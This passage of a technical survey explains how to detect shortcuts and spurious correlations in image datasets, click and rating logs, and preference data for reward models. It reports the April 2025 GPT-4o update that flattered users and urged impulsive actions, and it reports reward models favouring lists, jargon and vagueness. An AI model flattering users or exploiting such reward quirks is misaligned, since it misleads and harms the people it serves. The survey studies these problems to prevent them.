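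3. They ran the network on a collection from one health system, where COVID-19 patients and others came from the same hospitals during the same months. They assumed that sharpness did not differ between the groups, so the network should have an AUC close to 0.5.
4. They changed the sharpness of the COVID-19 images in that collection, which should raise the AUC to 1, and then of the others instead, which should lower it to 0.
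5. A network that passed both tests counted as certified and was ready to use on other collections.

They trained a second set of networks for contrast in the same way. All the networks passed, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56 in step 3 and almost exactly 1 or 0 in step 4. These are the results for one type of network on four COVID-19 collections:

| Collection | Sharpness AUC | Contrast AUC |
|---|---|---|
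| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UW | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, an early public collection released by computer scientists, contains both shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other three collections, which medical professionals curated, contain neither. Their conclusion is reasonable, although some of the values differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error. The same sharpness network scored 0.56 in step 3 on data that the researchers considered clean, so it cannot distinguish a weak shortcut from its own errors.

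The detectors also flagged a mixture of real X-rays and computer-generated ones. The contrast AUC was 0.05, which is as strong a warning as 0.95 because the network separated the groups almost perfectly in the opposite direction.

A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the collection from step 3 scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other collections. The detectors' warning about COVIDx was therefore justified, but the comparison does not show how much of the failure came from sharpness and contrast, since the researchers did not retrain the classifier on images with these equalised.

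False alarms can occur if the disease itself changes the property the detector measures. Step 3 guards against this only if the reference collection is free of the shortcut. The method also misses any shortcut for which nobody has built a detector.

### Looking for factors that nobody has named

A variational autoencoder can help find candidate shortcuts without a list of attributes. One of its two networks compresses each image into a few numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from them. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a version trained so that each number tends to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position.

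1. They compress every image into 10 or 32 numbers, depending on the dataset.
2. They rank the numbers by how differently they are distributed under different labels, and also by the weight that a simple classifier gives them when it predicts the label.
3. For each of the highest-ranked numbers, they rebuild an image several times, changing that number from its lowest value to its highest and keeping the others fixed.
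4. A person looks at the resulting series of pictures, decides what the number represents, and judges whether it is a shortcut.

In a collection of lemon photographs labelled by quality, one number controlled the zoom. Bad lemons were shown in close-up more often than good ones, a shortcut that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. In a COVID-19 collection, one of the top numbers represented the patient's position, and patients with the disease appeared closer to the scanner. The method also found the background shortcut in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which water or land in the background predicts the species. In an audio dataset that the researchers had converted to images, it found a silence at the start of recordings.

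In all six datasets tested, the shortcut was among the top three numbers on both rankings. But every dataset contained a shortcut, so the experiments do not measure how often a judge would raise a false alarm on clean data. The top-ranked numbers will always differ between labels, if only because the labels describe real differences.

The method is most likely to miss small or faint features. The researchers shrank images to 128 by 128 pixels and described each with 32 numbers, which can capture the main shapes and colours but probably not a scanner's texture. A single number can also combine two properties. In the COVID-19 data, one number combined the patient's position with the appearance of the lungs, so a judge could mistake a shortcut for a sign of disease. The results also depend on settings such as how many numbers are used.

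*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to break an existing vision model's representation into many concepts that people can interpret. It then sorts the concepts into those that define a class, provide context or indicate bias, based on their meaning and their correlation with the label. It detected the backgrounds in Waterbirds and found unannotated objects that regularly appear together in everyday photographs.

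### Tests on embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers a pre-trained model uses to represent an image. ShortKit-ML, software by Cajas and colleagues, tests whether embeddings reveal a recorded attribute among images with the same label. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can also check a commercial model that returns only embeddings.

The software combines many tests because each detects a different kind of pattern. The simplest is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. On chest X-rays, probes recovered patients' sex but not their race, while several other tests flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode race in a more complicated way, which an audit based on probes would miss.

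The evidence for this is weak. Five tests raised alarms in many of the X-ray experiments, but three of them always raise an alarm, even on random data, and a fourth does so when the embedding has 512 dimensions. For each model, exactly the same tests flagged age and race, two attributes with little in common. This pattern could reflect the tests' thresholds more than the content of the images.

Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms but makes the screen less sensitive. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, requiring at least seven of 12 tests to agree raised no false alarms. Only five tests detected a shift of 0.2 standard deviations added to some of the values, so the rule would miss it. The number of tests that agree is also a poor guide to how visible an attribute is. With one model, only six of 13 tests flagged sex, although a probe predicted it with an F1 score of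 0.99.

These tests measure a kind of detectability, so screening also requires calculating utility. Finding out whether a classifier uses the attribute takes a separate experiment, such as varying how strongly a model encodes age.

### Backgrounds and watermarks in everyday photographs

ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, widely used to train and compare image classifiers. Its best-known shortcut affects the class "carton". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that many pictures of cartons have a watermark, with Chinese characters across the middle and a web domain or date in the bottom right corner, and that a common classifier uses the characters to recognise cartons. *SLANT* (2024) notes that researchers found this watermark by hand. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the watermarks affect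 many other classes, in every network it examined.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes. Their method starts from a trained classifier and looks for groups of images within each class:

1. For each training image, calculate how much each unit in the network's last hidden layer adds to the score for the image's class.
2. Within each class, find the main directions in which these contributions vary. This is principal component analysis, and each component tends to represent a group of similar images, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.
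3. For each of the top 128 components, start with a plain grey image and change it to make the component as strong as possible. The result shows what the component responds to.
4. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
5. Show a person each generated image, the five training images with the highest values for that component, and heatmaps of the areas that matter most. The person marks the component as spurious if it consistently represents something other than the object in question.

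One researcher marked 337 components as spurious, taking about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes. They included feeders for the hummingbird class, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. A feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird images, yet several classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds, an error that ordinary test accuracy would not reveal.

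To measure the problem, the team collected 75 photographs that showed the feature but not the object, for each of 100 features. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's score for the class separated these photographs from real test images of the class. A classifier that ignored the features would have an AUC close to 1. One large network averaged 0.80 after training on ImageNet alone, and 0.91 when it was first trained on a larger version with many more classes. Some of the features, including bird feeders, are themselves classes in the larger version. The team selected only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong, so these figures describe difficult cases and do not show how often a feeder alone misleads a classifier.

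An earlier audit of ImageNet found 630 spurious features but missed the hummingbird feeder. It examined single units of the network, which often responded to similar groups of images, and used looser criteria. Neuhaus and colleagues flagged only features strong enough to trigger the class by themselves, which reduces false alarms but excludes weaker shortcuts. Their method can also miss features that their classifier ignored or that fell outside the ten components per class. It requires a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images, because images generated with an ordinary network look like noise.

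### Naming cues with captions

Captions remove the need for a person to work out what each component represents. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use them to find biases in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection.
2. A language model extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and the software merges terms with the same meaning. Terms that occur fewer than ten times drop out.
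3. The vision-language model under examination ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
4. The software compares how often each term occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. It reports terms whose difference has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, usually with a minimum of 5 percentage points.

All the images in one test were faces, so a fair ranking for "person" should not favour any group. Compared with the whole collection, one model's top results had a higher share of images described as "Asian woman" (by 18.7 percentage points), "Asian man" (16.9) and "smiling" (12.3). The researchers repeated the query on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 went in the same direction in both collections, which suggests that most of them come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

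The captions do not need to be very accurate. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in a share *α* of the images that contain one and, by mistake, in a share *β* of those that do not. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

observed difference = (*α* − *β*) × true difference.

If *α* is 60% and *β* is 10%, a true difference of 20 points will appear as 10. The direction will still be correct as long as *α* is larger than *β*, but a true difference of 8 points would appear as 4 and fall below the minimum.

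The formula assumes that the captioning model makes the same errors in both groups of images. But the model might mention more of the smiles in the top-ranked images, for example because the faces there are clearer. If half the people in each group are smiling, and the model mentions 80% of the smiles in the top-ranked images but 60% in the whole collection, the measured difference will be 10 points when the true difference is zero. Testing many terms with uncorrected 95% intervals produces more false alarms.

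The same steps could screen a labelled dataset by comparing captions between labels instead of between the top-ranked images and the rest. Each caption term would then be a yes-or-no feature, so the exact tests and corrections used for words would apply. Parent and colleagues did not test this use. It would find only features described in the captions, which are likely to include a bird feeder but not a scanner's texture or a small difference in sharpness.

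A language model can also suggest likely cues before anyone looks at the images. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to suggest 32 for each of 100 ImageNet classes, including fishing rods for a species of fish and lily pads for alligators. Such a list covers objects that usually appear together, but it would probably omit an accident of data collection, such as a watermark on pictures of cartons, unless the language model's training data described it.

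## Screening preference data and usage logs

In the datasets described so far, somebody set out to label each example. Many models learn instead from labels made out of people's behaviour. A company keeps a usage log, a record of what users did, and treats a click as a sign of relevance or a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. Each of these actions also depends on things other than quality:

| Record | Label made from it | What else affects it |
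|---|---|---|
| Click on a search result | Relevant | Position on the page |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad answer | Which users bother to rate |
| Votes on a post | Good or bad post | When it appeared and how many people saw it |
| Choice between two answers | Better answer | Length, format and tone |

Choices between two answers matter most for chatbots, because developers use them to train reward models. A reward model scores each answer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual training method assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)), where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. Any feature that helps predict the choices can therefore raise an answer's score. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the options usually differ in many ways at once, so it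 is unclear which difference led to the choice.

### Position bias in clicks

People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so the top results collect clicks whatever their quality. The standard model of this position bias is

click probability = probability seen × probability relevant.

The probability that a user sees a result depends only on the result's position. Dividing the result's click rate by this probability gives the probability that a user who sees the result clicks on it.

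Suppose a search engine shows each of two results 1,000 times:

| Result | Position | Probability seen | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability seen | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 270 | 300 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | 120 | 600 | 0.60 |

Result A gets more than twice as many clicks as B, but B is twice as relevant. In training, the correction counts each click on A as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 clicks and each click on B as 1/0.2 = 5.

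Position bias can turn an irrelevant feature into a shortcut. Suppose every result has a relevance of 0.4, and the current ranking puts 80% of results with long titles in position 1 and the other 20% in position 3. For short titles it does the reverse. Users will click on 30.4% of the long titles and 13.6% of the short ones, an odds ratio of 2.8, even though title length has nothing to do with relevance. A model trained on the raw clicks would learn to copy the current ranking. Reweighting the clicks to correct for position gives both kinds of title the correct relevance of 0.4.

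Shuffling the results for a small share of users is the most reliable way to estimate how likely users are to see each position. Every position then gets the same mix of results, so any difference in click rates comes from position. If users click on 18% of the shuffled results in position 1 and 4% of those in position 3, they see the first position 4.5 times as often as the third. This ratio is enough to compare results with one another.

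Reweighting makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of B's relevance is about 0.05, the same as from 91 displays that users were certain to see. Reweighting also can't help with a result the search engine never displayed, since it has no clicks to reweight. The model fails if people click the top result because they trust the search engine, since position then affects the second factor too. Even a perfect correction for position leaves other shortcuts in place, such as a misleading headline that attracts clicks wherever it appears.

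### When few users rate

Ratings have a similar problem that is harder to correct. Most users never press a rating button, and those who do may differ from the rest. Among the ratings that a company receives,

odds of a thumbs-up = odds that a user is satisfied × (share of satisfied users who rate ÷ share of dissatisfied users who rate).

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 plain answers and 100,000 flattering ones, and each kind satisfies 80% of users. Dissatisfied users rate 2% of the answers they get, whether plain or flattering. Satisfied users rate 1% of the plain answers but 2% of the flattering ones, because flattery makes them more willing to leave a rating.

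| Answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Flattering | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

Flattering responses have twice the odds of a favorable rating, although the flattery made nobody more satisfied. A significance test would almost certainly flag this association.

If the chance that a user leaves a rating depends only on logged variables such as country or device, the company can reweight ratings as it does clicks. Here the chance depends on the user's opinion, which the log does not contain for people who didn't rate. So the company has to collect ratings from a random sample of users, including some who would not have volunteered one, and compare them with the voluntary ratings. A few heavy users can also supply most of the ratings, so the company needs the clustered tests described earlier.

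### Changes of product version

Logs often cover several versions of a product. Willison writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on an OpenAI post, that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had five major updates after its launch in May 2024. A year of its ratings therefore covers several different models.

An update can create a spurious correlation by changing two things at once. Suppose the second version of a chatbot is more accurate than the first and also uses more bulleted lists, and each version has 10,000 ratings:

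| Version | Answers with lists | Positive ratings, with lists | Positive ratings, without lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 7,000 | 75% | 75% |
| Both together | 9,000 | 72% | 64% |

Lists make no difference within either version, but in the pooled data they have an odds ratio of 1.4 and a z-score of about 11. This is because most of the lists come from the more accurate version.

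The remedy is to test each feature within each version and combine the results. This fails if a feature appears in every answer from one version and none from the other, because neither version then has answers both with and without the feature to compare. Running two versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random also helps. Otherwise, a change in ratings after a release could come from new users, a redesigned rating button or an event in the news.

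### What raters like apart from quality

A company that pays people to compare two answers controls what they see and can randomise the order. The answers still differ in style. To test one feature, only the pairs in which one answer has it and the other does not are informative. If raters chose the answer with the feature in *c* of these pairs and the answer without it in *r*, then

*z* = (*c* − *r*) / √(*c* + *r*).

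Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data that many open reward models use. When only one answer contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If 500 pairs differed in jargon this way, the z-score would be just under 2, which is weak evidence in a screen of many features.

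These counts cannot separate a feature from whatever accompanies it, so the researchers also edited answers. They studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites carry traces of the rewriting.

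Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same pairs:

- The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%.
- On lists they disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too.
- On jargon and vagueness they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

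The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by reward models and by people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked.

The correlation of −0.12 may slightly overstate people's dislike. Judges could declare a tie, and the paper's definition of disagreement counts anything short of a majority for the edited answer as a vote against it. If the correlation uses the same labels, ties lower it. But ties are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between −0.12 and +0.36.

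Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. This explanation fits lists, which raters clearly favoured. It fits vagueness and length less well, because their correlations with choices in the training data were about the same as with people's choices on the edited pairs. Screening the labels might therefore miss a feature that the trained model comes to favour. The preference could come from the language model a reward model is built on, or from other features that accompany vagueness in the training data.

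Whether a cue is associated with chosen or rejected answers also depends on the dataset. In one part of the benchmark that Ravuru and Srivastava searched, long answers and bullet points were more common among the rejected answers.

### Finding candidate features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers already suspected these five features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find candidates without starting from a list. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that activates a few features from a larger set for each input and rebuilds the input from them. Because each input gets only a few features, each feature tends to represent something people can recognise.

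1. A text model converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, and the software subtracts one from the other. The result represents how the answers differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with an average of four active per pair.
3. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values and describes in a phrase what distinguishes the answers.
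4. A second language model reads 300 other pairs and uses the phrase to judge which answer has more of the feature. If its judgments do not correlate with the feature's values, after a Bonferroni correction, the researchers discard the feature.
5. A logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

The first four steps don't use the raters' choices, so a team can run them before paying for any ratings. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, since raters' choices can't reveal a preference for something that never differs within a pair.

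Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features it found:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
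| PRISM, conversations about contested topics | Declines to give an opinion | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit, votes on replies | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The sustainability result shows why someone has to read examples before interpreting a feature. The researchers found that most of the questions had nothing to do with sustainability, and raters had marked down answers for bringing it up. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

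Many of the refusals on LMArena were correct responses to harmful requests, but voters preferred the other answer. An answer that didn't refuse was part of what those voters wanted, but a developer who needs a safe model does not want it to learn that preference.

Pooling datasets can hide or mix such effects. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Raters within one dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% had the opposite preference.

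Movva and colleagues compared the features with some raters' written explanations to check that the features reflect real reasons. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766, so the labels contain a good deal of information that these features miss.

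The method uses embeddings of the answers alone, so it may miss features that depend on the question, such as sycophancy, which is a relation between an answer and what the user has said. The researchers found that adding the question did not improve their predictions overall, but a few features could still depend on it. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The regression controls only for length, so it cannot separate related features such as headings and bold text.

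Other researchers use sparse autoencoders on the internal representations of a language model or reward model, and their results need the same care. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the ten features that best separate preferred answers on TruthfulQA, and reports that four relate to judging whether a statement is correct. One of the four is "negation or disagreement", which could equally be a shortcut, since Namjoo and colleagues found that negation alone predicts many of TruthfulQA's labels. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o name the features of a reward model and sorts them by whether they correlate with human preference. It presents a feature for calculations and programming as a sign of technical competence, but the correlation would look the same if raters were impressed by text that only looks technical.

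### Raters who share a bias

The usual check on preference data is whether raters agree. This catches carelessness and individual quirks, but it cannot catch a bias the raters share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that annotators' working conditions could be a source of shared bias. Some annotators work for long periods with distressing material, under time pressure and with little support, which could make them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it changes how people compare chatbot answers.

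In their model, if a share *f* of the judgments comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by *δ*, the overall probability rises by *f* × *δ*. With *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, the increase is 3 percentage points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not change it.

Shared conditions also make the shift hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 each judge one pair, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. By the formula for clustered data, the variance inflation is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the effective sample size is about 48. The standard error of a share near 50% is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, which is too large to reveal a shift of 3 points. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real correlation for this kind of work.

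A bias that raters share can make the data look better by raising their agreement rate. Two raters who each independently choose the validating answer half the time agree on 50% of pairs. If strain makes both choose it 65% of the time, they agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%.

Companies rarely record how raters feel, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for indirect signs. With timestamps and rater identifiers, an analyst can check whether choices drift during a long session or after a run of distressing prompts. The drift should remain after the analyst controls for the topic, the version of the model that wrote the answers and any change in the raters' instructions. Without these controls, the analyst could easily mistake the effect of a product update for a change in the raters.

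### Judgments found in the world

Some preference data comes from decisions that people made for their own reasons, such as accepting a paper or voting for a joke. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million such judgments of 2.8 million texts in a dataset called CreativePreferences. To learn how much of people's taste can be put into words, they compared a model trained on the full texts with models given only scores on stated criteria. A shortcut would give the first model an unfair advantage, so they had to search for shortcuts.

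The team found many shortcuts while collecting the texts. In one task, the label was whether a very short story had made a magazine's annual Top 50. The team had downloaded the winners from live websites and the other stories from a web archive, and the source alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.90. When the team took both sets from the archive, the AUC of a simple word-based classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.54. For posts that share links, features such as the time of posting, the age of the post and the website predicted votes with an AUC of 0.84 before the team balanced those features.

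The label can also leak into the text. Reddit users whose jokes do well often add a line thanking readers for an award. A model can use this line to predict that the joke was popular, so the team deleted such additions.

For the remaining features, Spangher and colleagues designed an audit with three main parts.

**Channel tests** check what a criterion responds to. One test shuffles the words of each text, which destroys a joke's timing but preserves its length and vocabulary. If a criterion meant to measure timing still predicts the label on the shuffled text, it must be measuring something else. Another test trains a classifier on short runs of characters, which pick up traces of how the text was collected. A criterion that closely tracks this classifier's score is suspect.

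**Path tests** check whether a criterion still predicts the label when a suspected shortcut is held fixed, for instance among texts of similar length or from the same period.

A language model judges whether each criterion measures the quality of the work or something about its collection, selection or context, because the statistics cannot determine this. A second model resolves disagreements.

To validate the audit, the researchers planted a footnote mark in 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They also wrote two criteria that respond to the mark, one of them disguised as a matter of craft ("typographic closure after the punchline"). They then added an artificial link between votes and posting date, and tested the audit on leaks they had already found by hand:

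| Case | Result | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mark, disguised criterion | AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when the mark is held fixed | Three statistical tests |
| Planted mark, openly named criterion | AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.50 | Three statistical tests |
| Posting date in a skewed sample | AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.53 within periods | Path test |
| "[WIP]" (work in progress) in 1,848 titles of code submissions | Among the strongest signals in the character classifier | Channel test |
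| Automatic notice in 85 of 141,644 titles | 19% accepted with the notice, 86% without it | Test of listed phrases; the character classifier missed it |
| 112 genuine quality criteria | None flagged | – |
| 68 known nuisance criteria | 6 flagged by the statistics | Language model, for the rest |

The statistical tests raised no false alarms on the 112 genuine criteria, though their true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.6%. But they flagged only 9% of the nuisance criteria. Shuffling the words also missed the planted mark, because it moved the mark away from the end of the joke without removing it. Only a test that works from a list of phrases found the notice, and someone had to think of adding the notice to that list first.

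Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone cannot settle which associations are spurious, so the low figure of 6 out of 68 does not mean that better statistics would have found the others. The same limitation makes the word "known" doubtful, because the 68 came from the study's own list of nuisance criteria, and a language model makes the final decision about what goes on that list. When the model later classifies them as nuisances, it is partly repeating its earlier decision.

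Some of its decisions are debatable. For jokes, it classified familiar puns as a spurious feature, though many people would call a stale pun a worse joke. For peer review, it classified memorable titles as spurious. Answer position, a clearer case, was among the strongest spurious features for votes on mathematics answers, where the model had no access to the page layout that had influenced the voters.

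The model's performance depended substantially on the declared features. The full model predicted votes on jokes with an AUC of 0.747. Removing the part of its score that 58 declared features could predict lowered the AUC to 0.641, while doing the same with shuffled copies of those features lowered it by only 0.004. The first removal may also have taken out some information about quality, since a feature such as length can correlate with better writing.

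Only six of the study's 14 checks ran on every task. The most useful practice to copy from the audit is recording each test's result next to the assumption behind it, so that others can challenge the decision.

### Thumbs-up data and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A shortcut in user ratings contributed to the failure of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

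The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the influence of its other reward models.

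The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because a sample of users had reacted positively to the new version. That trial had the same weakness as a random split of a biased dataset. If users reward flattery in the training data, they are likely to reward it in the trial too.

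Hired raters may not reveal this problem either. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time, but they were reading replies to opinions that researchers had written. When ChatGPT users rate replies, they are the ones being flattered. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

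Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's diagnosis because they do not have the ratings. A screen could have tested it by comparing how often users approved of flattering and plain answers of similar accuracy, then asking the same users about those answers a week later.

### Screening logs without reading them

The obvious way to investigate a suspicious feature in a log is to read the conversations, but privacy limits when an analyst can do so. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers. European data protection law requires companies to use only the personal data they need, and only for purposes compatible with those it was collected for. Some users refuse permission altogether. Removing names is not enough to protect users' identities. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers, and *New York Times* reporters identified one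 woman from her searches.

Many of the tests in a screen need only a table of counts. Differential privacy makes it possible to release such a table while limiting what it reveals about any one person:

1. Software checks each rated conversation for the feature, so that nobody has to read it.
2. For each user, it keeps one rated conversation chosen at random. This also makes the examples independent of one another if the users are.
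3. It counts the users in each of the four combinations of feature and rating.
4. It adds random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, and releases only the noisy counts.
5. The analyst calculates the odds ratio from these counts and includes the noise in its standard error.

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any particular release by a factor of at most e^*ε*. For *ε* = 0.5 the factor is 1.65, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

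Suppose answers with a flattering phrase received 120 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and other answers received 3,000 and 1,500. The odds ratio is 2. Its z-score would be about 3.4 without the noise added for privacy and is typically about 3.0 with it, so the noise weakens the evidence only slightly here.

Screening many features requires far more noise, because each release reveals a little more about the same people. In the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* add up. Sharing a total of 0.5 among 1,000 features raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 2,800, which is too large for these counts to be useful. More refined accounting reduces the noise but does not remove the problem. It is better to find candidate features in conversations that users have agreed to share, then test perhaps ten of them on the full log. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 28, which matters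 little for counts in the thousands.

The analyst also has to decide in advance what to count. If the table does not separate product versions, nobody can tell from the totals whether a feature made users happier or was just released alongside a better model.

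## Testing whether a model uses a flagged feature

Models trained on the same data can use different flagged features, as BERT and RoBERTa did, so finding out which ones a model uses requires experiments on that model.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) attribute a model's use of features to two properties, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Unlike detectability, availability concerns what a network picks up while learning something else.

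The researchers generated artificial data to separate the two properties. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it between 50% and 90% of the time. They multiplied each number by a scaling factor and spread it over 100 input values. A larger factor makes a feature more available because the feature then accounts for more of the variation in the input, but adds no information about the label.

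In one study, researchers trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 inputs that covered the range of both hidden numbers. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough scaling factor, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear ones were nearly unbiased.

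The same thing happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, an image network relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more predictive. Size may therefore help explain why models rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for wide two-layer networks with a common type of nonlinear unit. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the scaling factor and *μ* is the distance of each label's average from zero, in standard deviations. If the core feature is right 90% of the time (*μ* = 1.28), the network is more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time (*μ* = 1.04) once the shortcut's scaling factor is about 24% larger than the core feature's. For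 a shortcut that is right 60% of the time (*μ* = 0.25), the scaling factor must be about five times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, and it predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to but not by how much.

It also implies that linear networks have no such preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a different conclusion for data in which most examples contain the shortcut, such as Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds appear against water. In their analysis, even a linear network learns the shortcut faster and still gives it more weight after training, as long as the examples within each group vary enough, so a simple model isn't guaranteed to avoid the shortcut.

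### Evidence from language models

Availability matters in language models too. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model from how easy the feature is to extract after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this work.

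*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained models on template sentences about people in two languages and tested how well the models generalised from one language to the other. Including more of the same content in both languages made the language of a sentence less informative, and writing one language in capitals made the language easier to recognise. For any given proportion of shared content, the models generalised best when the language was hardest to recognise.

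The evidence from large pre-trained models is less direct. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting a language model to label answers as correct or incorrect without human labels. Planting a cue related to sycophancy in a set of maths problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with a punctuation cue, and within 2 points with a cue based on grammatical tense. The researchers hypothesize that sycophancy is more salient to the model. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the dataset containing the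 correlations. None of these studies varies predictivity and availability independently in a large pre-trained model.

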